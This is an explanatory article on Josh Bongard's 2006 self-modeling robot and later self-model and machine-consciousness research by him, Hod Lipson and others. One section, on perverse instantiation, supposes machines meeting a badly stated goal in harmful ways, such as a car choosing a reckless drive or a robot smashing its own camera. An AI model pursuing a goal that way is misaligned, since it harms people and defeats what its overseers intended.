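# Josh Bongard on machine self-models, self-awareness and consciousness

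## The 2006 robot that learned the shape of its own body

Josh Bongard is a Canadian roboticist and a professor of computer science at the University of Vermont. He is best known for robots that build models of their own bodies and, later, for helping to design living machines made from frog cells. He earned his doctorate at the University of Zurich under Rolf Pfeifer. According to UC San Diego's *Rockwood Memorial Lecture* (2009), he was a postdoctoral associate under Hod Lipson at Cornell University from 2003 to 2006, before moving to Vermont. His laboratory there studies the role of body shape and evolution in cognition, according to the university's profile, *Josh Bongard*. In the University of Vermont interview *Prof. Joshua Bongard*, he said he was trying to find out what intelligence is and how to build it into a machine.

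In November 2006 Bongard, Victor Zykov and Lipson published "Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling" in the journal *Science*. Their four-legged robot worked out how its parts fitted together and used this model to find a way to move forward. When it lost part of a leg, it revised the model and found another way. Whether such a machine has taken a step toward self-awareness depends largely on how self-awareness is defined.

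A *self-model* is a machine's internal model of its own body, which it uses to predict what its actions will do. *Self-simulation* means running that model to try out an action before performing it. *Self-awareness*, in the functional sense, means having and using information about oneself. It comes in degrees and implies nothing about feeling. A phone that dims its screen when its battery runs low has a little of it. A creature or machine has *phenomenal consciousness* if there is something it is like to be that creature or machine. The 2006 experiments measured how well a robot predicted and moved, so they bear only on functional self-awareness. The distinction also matters for Lipson, who told Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?* (2019) that he wanted to meet an intelligent non-human species in his lifetime, and who hopes to build one.

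*Embodied cognition* is the view that thinking depends on the body and its interaction with the world, not on the brain or program alone. Pfeifer and Bongard defended it in their book *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, published in the same month as the robot paper. According to the summary in the University of York's *Books : reviews*, they argue that the body both constrains thought and makes it possible. Bongard and Lipson (2014) describe an extreme case in *Evolved Machines Shed Light on Robustness and Resilience*. Some two-legged machines can walk down a slope with no controller, because gravity and the shape of their legs produce the walking motion.

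Given this background, the self-modeling robot was a slightly odd thing for Bongard to build. Much of the embodied school opposed internal models, and its roboticists, including Pfeifer, emphasized machines that act well by reacting directly to the world. *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006), a companion study, described the method as a way of joining the two approaches. The robot has an internal model, but it must move in order to build it.

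### How the algorithm works

Engineers usually write a robot's mathematical model by hand, and it becomes wrong as soon as a leg breaks. A robot without a model can still recover by physical trial and error, but that takes hundreds or thousands of attempts. Bongard told Scientific American in 2006 (*Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured*) that a damaged planetary rover might hurt itself further or fall off a cliff while experimenting. A robot that models itself can make nearly all of its attempts in simulation.

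The robot had a flat central body and four legs, each with two motorized joints. Eight sensors reported the joint angles, but the researchers used these only to check that the motors had reached their commanded positions. Everything the algorithm learned about the body's layout came from two tilt sensors, one for left and right and one for forward and back. The robot had no camera and could not directly detect how its parts were connected.

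The robot first performs a random motor action and records the resulting tilt. The software then builds 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body with its parts joined in some arrangement. It adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded tilt when given the same motor commands.

*Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams* (Bongard, 2009), a follow-up on the same kind of robot, describes one way to make this adjustment. The program copies a candidate, changes one number in the copy at random (such as where a leg attaches), and runs both in a physics simulator. The program keeps the one with the smaller error, which is the average gap in degrees between the tilts the real robot recorded and the tilts the candidate predicted, over every action performed so far. After 200 rounds, the 15 candidates usually fit the data fairly well, but they may still describe very different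 bodies, since many bodies would tilt the same way in response to one or two commands.

To separate the 15 candidates, the algorithm searches for the motor command for which their predictions differ most, and the robot performs that command next. As a made-up example, suppose only three candidates remain and the algorithm is comparing two actions. The figures are the left/right tilt that each candidate predicts, with tilts to the right as positive numbers.

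| Candidate body (illustration) | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4° | −12° |
| B | 5° | 0° |
| C | 6° | 12° |

If the robot performs action 1 and tilts by 5°, all three candidates are within a degree of the truth. A little friction or sensor noise could explain the difference, so the robot has learned almost nothing. The predictions for action 2 are far more spread out, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 96, against about 0.7 for action 1. The algorithm therefore picks action 2. If the real body then tilts 11° to the right, candidate C is off by one degree, B by 11 and A by 23. In the next round of fitting, A and B must change a great deal or be replaced by better candidates.

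The 2009 version scores actions by this kind of variance and subtracts a penalty for delicate poses. A robot balanced on two opposite legs may stay level while an almost perfect model of it topples over, which would greatly lower the good model's score. To avoid this, the program makes slightly altered copies of its candidate models and lowers the score of any action for which the copies and the originals give different results.

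In the *Science* experiments, the robot went through the cycle of acting, fitting and choosing 16 times. Bongard and Lipson remarked that its movements look random from a distance, although the algorithm selected each one after the first for the information it would provide.

The software then uses the best self-model to find a gait. It searches in simulation for a sequence of motor commands that carries the simulated body forward, and the physical robot performs the best sequence found. This step is the most demanding test of the self-model, because the model was fitted using only tilt but must now predict distance traveled, which the robot has never measured. An explicit simulation can make those predictions because a simulated body with the right parts in the right places will also slide and lurch in roughly the right way. Bongard and his colleagues gave this as a reason for not using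 a neural network that had learned only to predict orientation. They also liked being able to look at an explicit model and see whether it was correct.

If the sensors later give unexpected readings, or an outside signal indicates a change, the cycle starts again from the best existing model. The researchers tested this by removing the lower part of one leg. Bongard and Lipson later described the robot as resilient, meaning that it could drop a behavior that no longer worked and produce a new one. They distinguished this from robustness, which is carrying on despite noise or change.

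### What the experiments found

To test whether choosing the actions mattered, the team compared the full algorithm with two simpler versions. The first performed 16 random actions and then did all its modeling. The second alternated between acting and modeling, but its actions were still random. Each version had 30 runs before the damage and 30 after it, with 16 physical actions per run. Each run used about 250,000 internal simulations before the damage and closer to 300,000 after it.

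| | Random actions, then modeling | Random actions alternating with modeling | Chosen actions alternating with modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body plan | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 13 of 30 (43.3%) |
| Average model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Average error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

The error figures are much more convincing evidence than the success rates. With only 30 runs each, 13 successes against 8 could plausibly be luck (a standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.18). By contrast, the full algorithm's models were more than two centimeters closer to the truth on average, and the results varied little enough between runs that chance is a poor explanation. After the damage, its estimates also varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.55 cm against roughly 3 cm for the other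 two. The true length of the broken leg was 9.7 cm, so a typical estimate was off by a little over a fifth of that.

Even the full algorithm got the body plan wrong in 17 of 30 runs. In the companion study, where the robot performed only nine random actions, Bongard and colleagues had one complete success in ten runs. That task isn't directly comparable, since the program also had to work out the leg lengths and how each joint turned, but the result suggests how hard the problem is for a machine with so little data.

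The robot can't check its self-model against its real body, but according to the paper, disagreement among the 15 candidate models can warn it that a run has gone badly. Across the 30 runs of the full algorithm, the Spearman correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.425, where 1 means that the two rank the runs identically and 0 means that they have no consistent relation. Disagreement is therefore only a loose guide to error, but the robot can measure it without seeing its real body. For self-awareness in the functional sense, this correlation is arguably the most interesting number in the paper, because it means that the system had some information about how far to trust its self-model.

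The team used this measure to pick the run whose candidate models agreed most, and used the best model from that run for the walking test. They searched for a gait in that model 30 times, each time from a different random start, and had the physical robot perform all 30 results, along with 30 random behaviors for comparison. The designed gaits showed a clear forward trend that the random behaviors lacked. According to Scientific American, the robot threw its body forward somewhat like an inchworm before the damage and hobbled afterwards. For the damaged robot, the paper's main text gives an example gait and a film, but no second set of 30 trials.

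The predicted and actual distances did not match exactly. Bongard and his colleagues attributed the differences mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures, from which a small disturbance can tip the robot either way.

### What the engineers supplied

The robot's designers set distance traveled as its goal, as Peter Weiss noted in *Science News*, so the robot did not choose to walk. The robot used its self-model to pursue that goal.

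The algorithm also began with assumptions about the robot's body. Candidate bodies had to be flat arrangements of eight limbs, joined in chains or branches. Bongard told Weiss there were about 100,000 possible arrangements. The 2009 follow-up lists what the program knew in advance in that version: the number of motorized parts, the mass and geometry of each, that the parts joined at right angles, and which way a positive command would turn a joint. The program had to discover how the parts connected. That is a real discovery, and a hard one to make from two tilt readings per action, but it is much narrower than finding out from scratch that it has a body. Bongard and Lipson's 2014 account overstates the original experiment when it says that they made no assumptions about the robot's structure.

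The repair was even more limited, because after the damage the algorithm kept the body plan it had already inferred and could only rescale the limbs. It could detect that a leg had become shorter, but not that a leg had come loose and reattached somewhere else.

"Autonomous" also needs some qualification. According to Scientific American, the researchers set the time between movements to 20 minutes, and Bongard expected a wireless link to a bank of computers to speed up the process. In the 2009 study, a desktop computer did the modeling, a memory card carried commands and data back and forth, and someone measured the tilt by hand. It's also unclear how well the method scales. Bongard later told Scientific American that robots with eight or a dozen moving parts are relatively easy to model, and asked whether a more complicated machine could still make a good model of itself.

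In the 2009 study, Bongard used one physical robot to stand in for teams of two or three, gave each imaginary member its own slight tilt bias, and let the members trade self-models. After ten cycles, none of the first six solo runs had found the correct body plan. When the members swapped several models at a time and combined the best-fitting parts, four of the first six runs with pairs had found it, as had five of the first six with trios. Each self-model included two numbers for the tilt bias of the robot that made it, which a robot receiving the model had to readjust. The rest of the model, which described how the parts connect, could evidently be used by any robot with the same kind of body. The word "self" here refers only to what the model describes.

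### Who was first, and what the paper claimed

The paper claimed that the robot was the first physical system able to recover its own topology, meaning the way its parts connect, with little prior knowledge. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that self-modeling robots already existed, both in a 2007 letter to *Science*, *Prototype resilient, self-modeling robots*, and on a web page, *Resilient, Self-Modeling Robots*. The web page cites soccer robots that Alexander Gloye's team built in 2004, which could relearn how to drive accurately after losing a wheel motor. Gloye's robots do seem to have used a learned model of themselves to recover from damage before the 2006 robot did, but they learned how commands related to movements, not how their bodies were put together, so the narrower claim about topology stands.

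In the paper, Bongard and his co-authors considered it unlikely that animals keep explicit models like the robot's, but they hoped the method might shed light on how brains form and update models of the body. Their boldest claim was that exploring in order to acquire predictive self-models "may play a critical role in achieving higher levels of machine cognition". The words "self-aware" and "conscious" do not appear in the paper's four pages. The closest it comes is a citation, attached to the claim about machine cognition, of a 2003 article by Francis Crick and Christof Koch that proposes a framework for consciousness. The trade magazine The Engineer headlined its report on the robot *The conscious robot*.

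## What Bongard said about self-awareness and self-prediction, 2006 to 2011

Bongard's own words were milder than that headline, although they went further than the *Science* paper. He told The Engineer that the robot could "build up a sense of self", which he said was new in robotics, and that this suggested "something about the nature of self-awareness". The robot starts out with little awareness of its body, he said, and by moving around it builds "a sense of itself, a simulation of its own body". He wondered whether something similar happens in human brains, and said researchers might someday use robots to study human self-awareness and curiosity.

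The three claims here need different evidence: that the robot has a model of its body, that this model is a sense of self, and that brains may do something similar.

The experiment directly supports the claim about a body model. Many runs produced the wrong body plan, but the best self-model produced gaits that worked on the real machine.

Whether the robot's model is a sense of self depends mostly on what the term means. Bongard used "self-model" and "sense of self" interchangeably, and explained the latter simply as the robot simulating its body. This is a reasonable way to talk about self-awareness in the functional sense, and by this definition the robot has a sense of self, but that adds nothing to the claim that it has a model of its body. If a sense of self means recognizing a body as one's own, the experiment provides no evidence of it. Nothing in the algorithm marks what it models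 as "me", and *Resilient Machines* suggested that the same process of generating and testing hypotheses could also uncover the structure of biological networks or damaged structures. The model counts as a self-model because the robot uses it to choose its own movements.

The experiment collected no data on brains. In their companion study, Bongard and colleagues described how organisms form a body schema, the nervous system's working representation of the body, as an unsolved problem in neuroscience. Bongard said something similar in a 2010 interview with the University of Vermont's Honors College, where he noted that everyone has personal experience of being self-aware but relatively little is known about how self-awareness works. His remark about brains is best read as a proposal for research. The part about curiosity is more closely linked to the results, since a robot that looked for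 informative movements learned its body better than one that moved at random. That is a reason to look for a similar process in animals.

Lipson was bolder than Bongard, telling Reuters reporter Will Dunham that the robot was not self-conscious, which would mean "a robot thinking about itself thinking", but was "moving in the direction of consciousness, like a cat". In the same story, Bongard discussed the practical needs of planetary rovers.

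### Adami's dreaming robots

*Science* ran the robot paper with a commentary, "What Do Robots Dream Of?", by Christoph Adami, then at the Keck Graduate Institute in California. Adami compared the robot's internal simulations to dreams and proposed an extension, which Live Science's *Robots Might Benefit from Sleep, Too* quotes at length. A robot would spend the day exploring unfamiliar ground until an obstacle stopped it. At night it would replay its actions and infer a model of its surroundings. It would then use the model to invent actions that might get it past the obstacle, or at least reveal more about it, and try them in the morning. The 2006 robot had modelled only its own body. According to Dunham, Adami joked that such robots "seem to prefer to dream about themselves rather than electric sheep", and suggested that they might have helped explain what dreams are for.

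Bownds (2007), in *Robot Dreams*, reprinted an exchange of letters that followed in *Science*. R. Conduit, a reader, pointed out that human dreams combine distorted images from many times and places rather than simply replaying the day. Conduit thought that a robot would need a "sleep" algorithm that scrambled its memories in the same way. Without one, Conduit saw no reason why replaying events should be better than trying again in the real world.

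Lipson, Zykov and Bongard answered that their robot had invented short new actions to test its competing self-models, rather than just replaying its experiences. Many of the actions and candidate bodies looked contorted, but they served a purpose. The researchers wrote that human dreams may be brief and mangled for the same reason.

This is a good answer to the question about replay. As a theory of dreaming it has a gap, because the robot learned only when it physically performed the strange movement and compared the result with the predictions. A sleeping person lies mostly still and gets no such result, so a dream could at most prepare a test for the following day.

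The three men conceded that robots "may bear little or no direct relation to humans and their minds", but thought that some hypotheses about humans would be much easier to test in robots. They also thought that as robots grow more complex and their internal models become harder to read, engineers may need the indirect methods that researchers developed for studying people. The letter doesn't show which of the three wrote what, but Bongard signed it, and it is a more cautious version of what he had told The Engineer.

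### Why a damaged rover should rehearse

Bongard's main argument for self-models in 2006 was about robustness and doesn't depend on any view of self-awareness. Dunham quotes him as saying that a robot on another planet must be able to continue its mission if it is damaged and cannot report the problem to Earth. Ledford (2006), in *Injured robots learn to limp*, reports that Bongard also had search-and-rescue missions in mind. A robot in such a place has to recover alone, so he wanted it to rehearse in simulation instead of experimenting with its real body.

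How much time self-modeling saves depends on which figure is right. Scientific American quotes Bongard as saying that a rover can't perform "hundreds of thousands of trials". The phrase in the *Science* paper is "hundreds or thousands", which differs by one letter, so the reporter may have misheard him. At five seconds per movement, the time the magazine gives, 200,000 trials would keep a damaged robot moving for more than eleven days, while a thousand would take less than an hour and a half. The self-modeling robot's 16 test movements would take 80 seconds, not counting the computation in between. If the paper's figure is right, the argument for self-modeling depends more on the danger of each movement than on the time.

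The 2006 method only partly addresses the danger. It reduces the number of physical movements, but its rule for selecting them doesn't account for risk. For a rover at the edge of a cliff, the most informative movement could also be the most dangerous. Computing power is also a problem, because a rover that has lost contact with Earth could use Bongard's wireless bank of computers only if those computers were nearby.

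A robot can also need fewer trials without rebuilding a model of its body. Adami (2015), in *Robots with instincts*, described a later method by Antoine Cully and colleagues that lets robots adapt quickly to unforeseen changes by searching a memory of what has worked before. The rover argument therefore supports rehearsal and stored experience in general, and supports self-models as one way to provide them.

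Bongard soon tried having a robot rehearse a danger that came from its surroundings instead of its body, much as Adami had proposed. *Synthesizing Physically-Realistic Environmental Models from Robot Exploration* (Bongard, 2007) describes simulations in which a four-wheeled robot had to find out how fast it could cross a field of boulders without tipping over. Testing this directly would have tipped the robot over, so it first crossed the field slowly, with its wheels turning at 0.4 to 0.6 revolutions per second, and recorded how its body tilted.

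The program then built model terrains and drove a virtual copy of the robot across them. It compared how long the body had spent at each angle in the model and in the original, and changed the number and size of the boulders until the two records were similar. Given enough driving time, it settled on the correct boulder radius of 25 centimeters, but it rarely found the correct number of boulders, 100.

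Two of the resulting models, picked at random, were still good enough to predict when the robot would begin to tip. Both predicted a limit of 9 wheel revolutions per second, at least 15 times its exploring speed, and the robot did begin to tip at that speed on the original terrain. A deliberately bad model with a single small boulder predicted a limit of 13, which would have led to an accident. Another, with 200 large boulders, predicted a limit of 5 or lower, which would have made the robot needlessly slow.

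Bongard saw this as a reply to roboticists such as Rodney Brooks, who had argued against internal models partly because no model can be perfect. Bongard wrote that a model only has to suit the decision at hand. His terrain models could be used to set a speed limit but not to plan a route, because they didn't include the position of each boulder. The test was easier than a real-world test would be, because the "real" terrain was also a simulation. It followed exactly the same physics as the models, so the program only had to find two numbers.

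### The robot with two controllers

By 2011 Lipson's laboratory was also building robots that modeled their own behavior, an idea Zagal and Lipson had already written about in *Self-reflection in evolutionary robotics* (2009). Lipson presented the work in Washington that February, and Scientific American's *Automaton, Know Thyself* reported it as a case of robots becoming self-aware.

Zagal and Lipson (2011), in *Towards Self-reflecting Machines*, describe a robot with two controllers. The *innate controller* reacts directly to sensor readings. In their experiments it was a recurrent neural network, whose response can depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. The *reflective controller* observes the innate controller and models its behavior without access to its internal workings. When conditions change, the reflective controller leaves the innate one as it is and designs filters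 that redirect its existing skills.

In the experiment that Scientific American describes, the researchers rewarded the innate controller for chasing moving dots of blue light and avoiding red ones, then reversed the rule. The reflective controller altered the sensor data so that red dots looked blue and blue dots looked red, rather than retraining the innate controller. The innate controller still chased dots that appeared blue in the altered data, so the robot now chased red ones. According to Lipson, this took four to ten physical trials, compared with thousands for traditional evolutionary methods.

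That is a large reduction, but swapping two colors is close to an ideal case for the method. The robot could already chase and avoid, so one filter was enough to swap the targets. A filter can't supply a skill that the innate controller lacks.

The 2006 self-model predicted how the body would move in response to a motor command, whereas the reflective controller's model predicts what the innate controller will do in a given situation. Suppose a rover is approaching a steep slope. To foresee an accident, it may need both kinds of model, one of its controller to predict that it is about to turn sharply left and one of its body to predict that the turn would roll it over.

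A robot that can predict its own decisions has a kind of functional self-awareness that the 2006 robot lacked. It comes close to the "robot thinking about itself thinking" that Lipson set as the standard for self-consciousness in 2006. In the abstract of his 2011 talk, published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), he argued that such reflective processes are essential for consciousness and "perhaps ultimately a form of self-awareness".

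The design supports that argument less than the word "reflective" suggests, because the reflective controller examines the innate one from the outside, as it might examine a different machine, and has no model of itself. Lipson's group used a similar approach with two robots, in which one watched the other move toward a light and learned to predict its path well enough to lay a trap for it.

Bongard, who had no part in the study, did not mention consciousness in either of his two comments to Scientific American. He said the work could lead to robots that identify dangerous situations and learn from them "without having to physically go through them", which he said had been missing in robotics. His own boulder study had shown a version of this in simulation. A model of the controller would also make it possible to predict which dangers the robot was likely to steer itself into.

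He also doubted that the approach would scale up to more complicated machines, or to social robots that observe a human or something equally complex. The doubt seems well founded, since even with eight joints, the 2006 algorithm got the body plan wrong in more than half of its runs. Each added part multiplies the number of possible bodies. If a new limb could attach in any of ten places, the program would have ten times as many bodies to consider. Decisions may be even harder to model, because a controller with a memory can respond differently to the same scene depending on what came before, so a few observations may reveal little about it. Lipson remarked in the same article that the starfish robot had developed "phantom limb" syndrome, with a self-model that included limbs it didn't have. More complicated machines would have more ways to make such mistakes.

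### Good predictions and badly stated goals

Even if these problems were solved and a robot could predict its own decisions and movements accurately, it could still do harm if its goal was badly stated. Bongard discussed that kind of failure in a 2023 conversation with the philosopher Randall Harp and the poet Tina Escaja, published by the University of Vermont. He said that one of the first things he teaches his students is *perverse instantiation*, in which a machine does exactly what people asked for in a way that nobody wanted. His example was a self-driving car told to reach its destination as fast as possible. He compared robots to teenagers and blamed people, who "can't specify well enough" what they want machines to do and not do.

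Bongard did not connect this with self-models in the conversation. The connection is an inference from his work, not an argument he made.

In the 2006 robot, the self-model only predicted movements, and the robot chose the best ones by a separate goal, distance traveled. Bongard told The Engineer that the team commanded the robot to learn to move but "didn't tell the robot how to move". This freedom let it find a new gait after losing part of a leg. It also allows perverse instantiation, because the program accepts any movement that scores well, including one that would smash a camera mounted on the robot's back.

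Better self-prediction doesn't close that gap and can make it worse. Suppose Bongard's car is choosing between an ordinary drive of 20 minutes and a reckless one of 14, and only time counts. If its self-model is poor, it may wrongly predict that it can't take the corners at the higher speed, and choose the ordinary drive. An accurate self-model would predict that it can, so the car would choose the reckless drive. Similarly, the models in the boulder study correctly predicted that the robot would tip over at 9 revolutions per second, but that prediction makes a robot slow down only if someone has set a penalty for tipping over.

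Accurate self-prediction prevents accidents caused by a machine's ignorance of its own abilities. It could also help with badly stated goals, but only if people can read the self-model and check its predictions before the machine acts. With a self-model as easy to inspect as the 2006 one, someone could have seen the camera break in simulation and changed the goal.

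## Lipson's conscious machines and Bongard's emphasis on the body, 2019 to 2026

Lipson, who directs the Creative Machines Lab at Columbia University, has treated self-models as a first step toward conscious machines as well as a way to make robots safer. He told Quanta Magazine in 2019 that a system that can simulate itself "is to some degree self-aware", and that the degree depends on how accurate the simulation is and how far into the future it extends. On this view, predicting where one's hand is about to move and wondering why one exists are the same kind of question over different time spans.

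Lipson liked this definition because it makes self-awareness measurable. Engineers can compute the error of a robot's learned self-model and compare the model with one written by hand. He granted that philosophers might not accept this as self-awareness. He also thought that studying consciousness in humans first means starting with the hardest case, so he preferred to begin with a very simple machine.

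By January 2023 Lipson was applying a similar test to consciousness. Oliver Whang reported in The New York Times that Lipson's practical criterion for consciousness was the ability to imagine yourself in the future. The San Juan Daily Star reprinted the article as *‘Consciousness’ in robots was once taboo. Now it’s the last word*. Lipson recalled that he had to disguise his interest in consciousness early in his career, because talking about "the c-word" could keep a researcher from getting tenure.

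Defining self-awareness as self-simulation is harmless if the term is meant functionally. Defining consciousness that way is a much bigger step, because many people take the word to mean phenomenal consciousness, and a definition can't establish whether a robot feels anything.

### What Lipson's machines can do

*A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) describes a four-jointed robot arm that Lipson studied with his doctoral student Robert Kwiatkowski. The arm moved along about 1,000 random paths of 100 points each, and a neural network learned from the data how commands moved the arm's tip. Lipson stressed that the network started with no physics, whereas the 2006 robot had Newton's laws built in. After less than 35 hours of training, the self-model matched the real arm to within about four centimeters.

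The arm then had to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could recalibrate its position between steps. When it worked from the self-model without any feedback, which is a better test of the self-model's reliability, it succeeded only 44% of the time.

Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, modeled the whole arm instead of just its tip. Their self-model takes a point in space and a set of joint angles, and estimates how far the point would be from the arm's surface. A planning program can therefore test points on an obstacle to see whether any part of the arm would hit it.

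Five depth cameras around the arm recorded 7,888 poses, and the researchers used 90% of them for training. According to Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), the robot finished learning after about three hours. At the study's rate of eight seconds per pose, however, collecting the data alone would have taken more than 17 hours. The self-model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In a simulated test with 100 targets and an obstacle, the planner found 95 paths it predicted would be safe, and 92 of them were safe.

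In 2006 Bongard had valued being able to inspect a self-model, but this arm's self-model was harder to inspect. Lipson said "you can't just peek into a neural network", and his team struggled to display what it had learned. They eventually drew it as a flickering cloud that followed the arm, so people could check by eye whether the self-model matched the real arm, including after damage. Lipson called self-modeling "a primitive form of self-awareness" and the version in this arm "trivial compared to that of humans".

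The laboratory published two more self-models in journals in 2025. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, built a walking robot with 12 motors and a camera aimed at the ground. Its self-model takes five recent images and a possible motor command, and predicts how the body will move and turn. The robot compares 100 possible commands at once and performs the one with the best predicted result.

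The walking robot probably comes closest of these machines to Lipson's idea of imagining oneself in the future, but it imagines only one step ahead. It performed 7,000 steps in about 30 minutes, so one step is roughly a quarter of a second. By Lipson's measure of self-awareness, which includes how far ahead a machine can imagine itself, the robot has very little.

The claim that this robot learned without prior knowledge of its body also needs qualifying. The researchers first trained the self-model in a simulator, where they had entered the shape of the robot's main body and the measured mass of its parts.

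### How well they recover from damage

| Robot | Damage | New data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 arm | A deformed replacement part | About 10% of the original period of random movement | Resumed its task with little loss of performance |
| 2022 arm | A disconnected motor or an added plastic stick | 50 poses | Self-model matched the changed body after about 8 minutes of retraining |
| 2025 arm | A bent link | 10 to 10,000 images | Prediction error fell |
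| 2025 walking robot | A leg with its end link cut in half | 7,000 steps | Walked forward again |

For the 2022 and 2025 arms, recovery meant that the self-model was accurate again. The researchers did not report how well either arm then performed a task. The walking robot offers better evidence, since it veered right with its damaged leg and went forward after retraining, but Hu, Chen and Lipson gave this as an example and did not report a success rate.

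The 2022 arm could also diagnose some faults. The program searched for the joint angles that best explained what the cameras saw and compared them with the angles it had commanded. If one joint stayed at 90 degrees whatever the command, its motor had failed. If all the angles matched but the shape was wrong, the body had changed. The method assumed that only one of these two faults had occurred. Within that limit, the robot had information about what was wrong with it, which makes this a clearer case of functional self-awareness than the retraining.

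The walking robot still does not solve Bongard's rover problem well. It needed 7,000 physical steps to recover, while the 2006 robot used 16 movements per run. The older algorithm needed so little data because its designers had given it a physics simulator and a list of parts. A neural network with fewer built-in assumptions has to learn more from experience, and a damaged rover near a cliff may not survive half an hour of random movement.

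*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) explains that self-modeling needs many samples but can handle very large changes to a robot. By contrast, methods that adapt the controller directly often rely on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulated one.

### Two attempts to find a self in 2026

Lipson's laboratory has also looked for a self in networks that have no separate self-model. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn on the spot and hop, repeating the cycle many times. They grouped neurons that tended to be active together and measured how much each group changed between tasks. The largest group changed the least, by an average margin of 16.9 percentage points. They called this group the "self". The difference was much smaller in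 networks trained only to walk.

These neurons also mattered for learning. Freezing them while the robot learned a new behavior did less harm than freezing the same number of other neurons, but scrambling them did more harm.

Jhunjhunwala and his colleagues reasoned that the robot itself is the only thing all its tasks have in common. In their main experiment, however, the flat ground, gravity and friction also stayed the same, so the stable neurons could partly encode those. Changing the ground while keeping the body, and then the body while keeping the ground, would help separate the two explanations. The researchers explicitly made no claim of consciousness, and left open whether the stable neurons could make a robot more robust to joint damage.

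The other attempt came from outside Lipson's laboratory and addressed a gap in the 2006 work, whose algorithm did not mark the body it modeled as the robot's own. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a humanoid its joint readings and pictures from a fixed camera that showed both the robot and someone else, without telling it which body was its own. The program learned by matching joint readings to pictures, since the current readings should fit one of the bodies in the current picture but are unlikely to fit any body in a picture from another time.

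The robot picked out its own body in 99.69% of test images with a human, and in 99.50% of simulated images with an identical robot. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same kind of information, scored between 43% and 63%, where guessing would give about 50%. The robot then learned a self-model from the bodies it had picked out, and this model guided its hand to a target in 44 of 50 physical trials. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled half of the training examples, the overlap between the predicted and actual body fell from 0.90 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match.

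This is evidence of self-recognition in the functional sense. The humanoid has 29 joints, so the result also partly answers Bongard's 2011 doubt about whether self-modeling would scale to complicated machines. But the robot recognized itself by comparing two streams of data, which is no reason to think it felt anything.

### What Bongard's emphasis on the body adds

Whang also reported in the 2023 article that Bongard believes consciousness involves more than cognition and mental activity and "has an essentially bodily aspect". The wording is Whang's. This view doesn't obviously contradict Lipson's, since Lipson's robots have bodies, so the difference between them depends on what Bongard thinks a body contributes.

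For Lipson, a body mainly provides a boundary. He told Quanta Magazine that a system needs inputs, outputs and a place where one can draw the "self", and that a robot naturally has all three. He called robots his "first choice", which does not rule out a self-aware system with another kind of boundary.

In 2022, a Google engineer declared the company's chatbot LaMDA conscious. Lipson said that it was not self-aware and was "a bit like cheating", because it was running code written to complete a task. That objection is weak, since people wrote the code for his robots too. A better objection, based on his own definition, is that nobody had shown that LaMDA could simulate itself.

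Bongard gives the body a larger role, at least in intelligence. In an April 2023 New York Times article, reprinted by Jordan News as *Can intelligence be separated from the body?*, he said that "slapping a body onto a brain" does not produce embodied intelligence, and that the machine has to push against the world and observe how the world pushes back. He also told Scientific American that brains were "the thing that came last" in evolution.

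If Bongard would say the same of consciousness, then a conscious machine would need a history of physically interacting with the world as well as the self-model Lipson requires. Lipson's robots would meet this added condition to different degrees. The walking robot was retrained on the real movements of its damaged body. The 2022 arm learned what space it occupied by moving around, but its self-model doesn't include forces. The four-legged robot with the stable "self" learned in simulation.

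Lipson and Bongard might disagree most sharply over a machine like the one in *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots* (2025). The researchers put a language model into a mobile robot and found that the model could infer that it was a robot and how it moved. Lipson could count this as a small degree of self-awareness if the system can predict its own movements. Bongard might see it as a brain with a body merely added on.

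A stronger reading of "bodily" is that living tissue itself contributes something to consciousness that motors and plastic can't, which would rule out all of Lipson's machines. The reported sentence doesn't go that far, though Bongard's work on xenobots, which are made of frog cells, might seem to support this reading.

Antonio Chella, a roboticist at the University of Palermo, told Whang that consciousness requires language, and he builds robots that reason in an inner monologue. Nature's *Can AI ever be conscious?* (2026) discusses a book arguing that AI research, psychology and philosophy have neglected the body's part in consciousness.

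### Bongard's question and Harp's answer

Bongard came closer to the philosophical problem in his 2023 conversation with Harp and Escaja, published by the University of Vermont. He mentioned the common idea that humans and animals can do some "X" that machines never will, and said the deepest question is what exactly this X is. Later he asked Harp whether the machines of the last few decades had changed philosophers' long conversation about free will, intelligence and consciousness, or were "a distraction, a sideshow", but he didn't offer his own answer.

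Harp thought that machines had not fundamentally changed the conversation. Even if a chatbot's output became very similar to an ordinary person's, philosophers would still have to ask what more there is to being conscious. He thought LaMDA was almost certainly not conscious, but objected to Google's saying that it definitely wasn't, because nobody has a good way to evaluate the claim.

Harp then discussed what consciousness seems to require. A system may need to monitor its own internal workings, and its states may need some unity over time, like a stable personality. He pointed out that engineers can build self-representations into a system and make it a more capable agent. He asked whether doing so brings it any closer to consciousness, and what else could be needed.

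Lipson's machines already have simple versions of several items on Harp's list. They represent their own bodies, and some detect when their predictions fail. The 2026 work on stable neurons was an attempt to find something that persists through change. Harp's question is whether adding more of these abilities would ever be enough. He said some philosophers also require "what-is-it-likeness", and he did not know what evidence would convince a skeptic that a machine had it.

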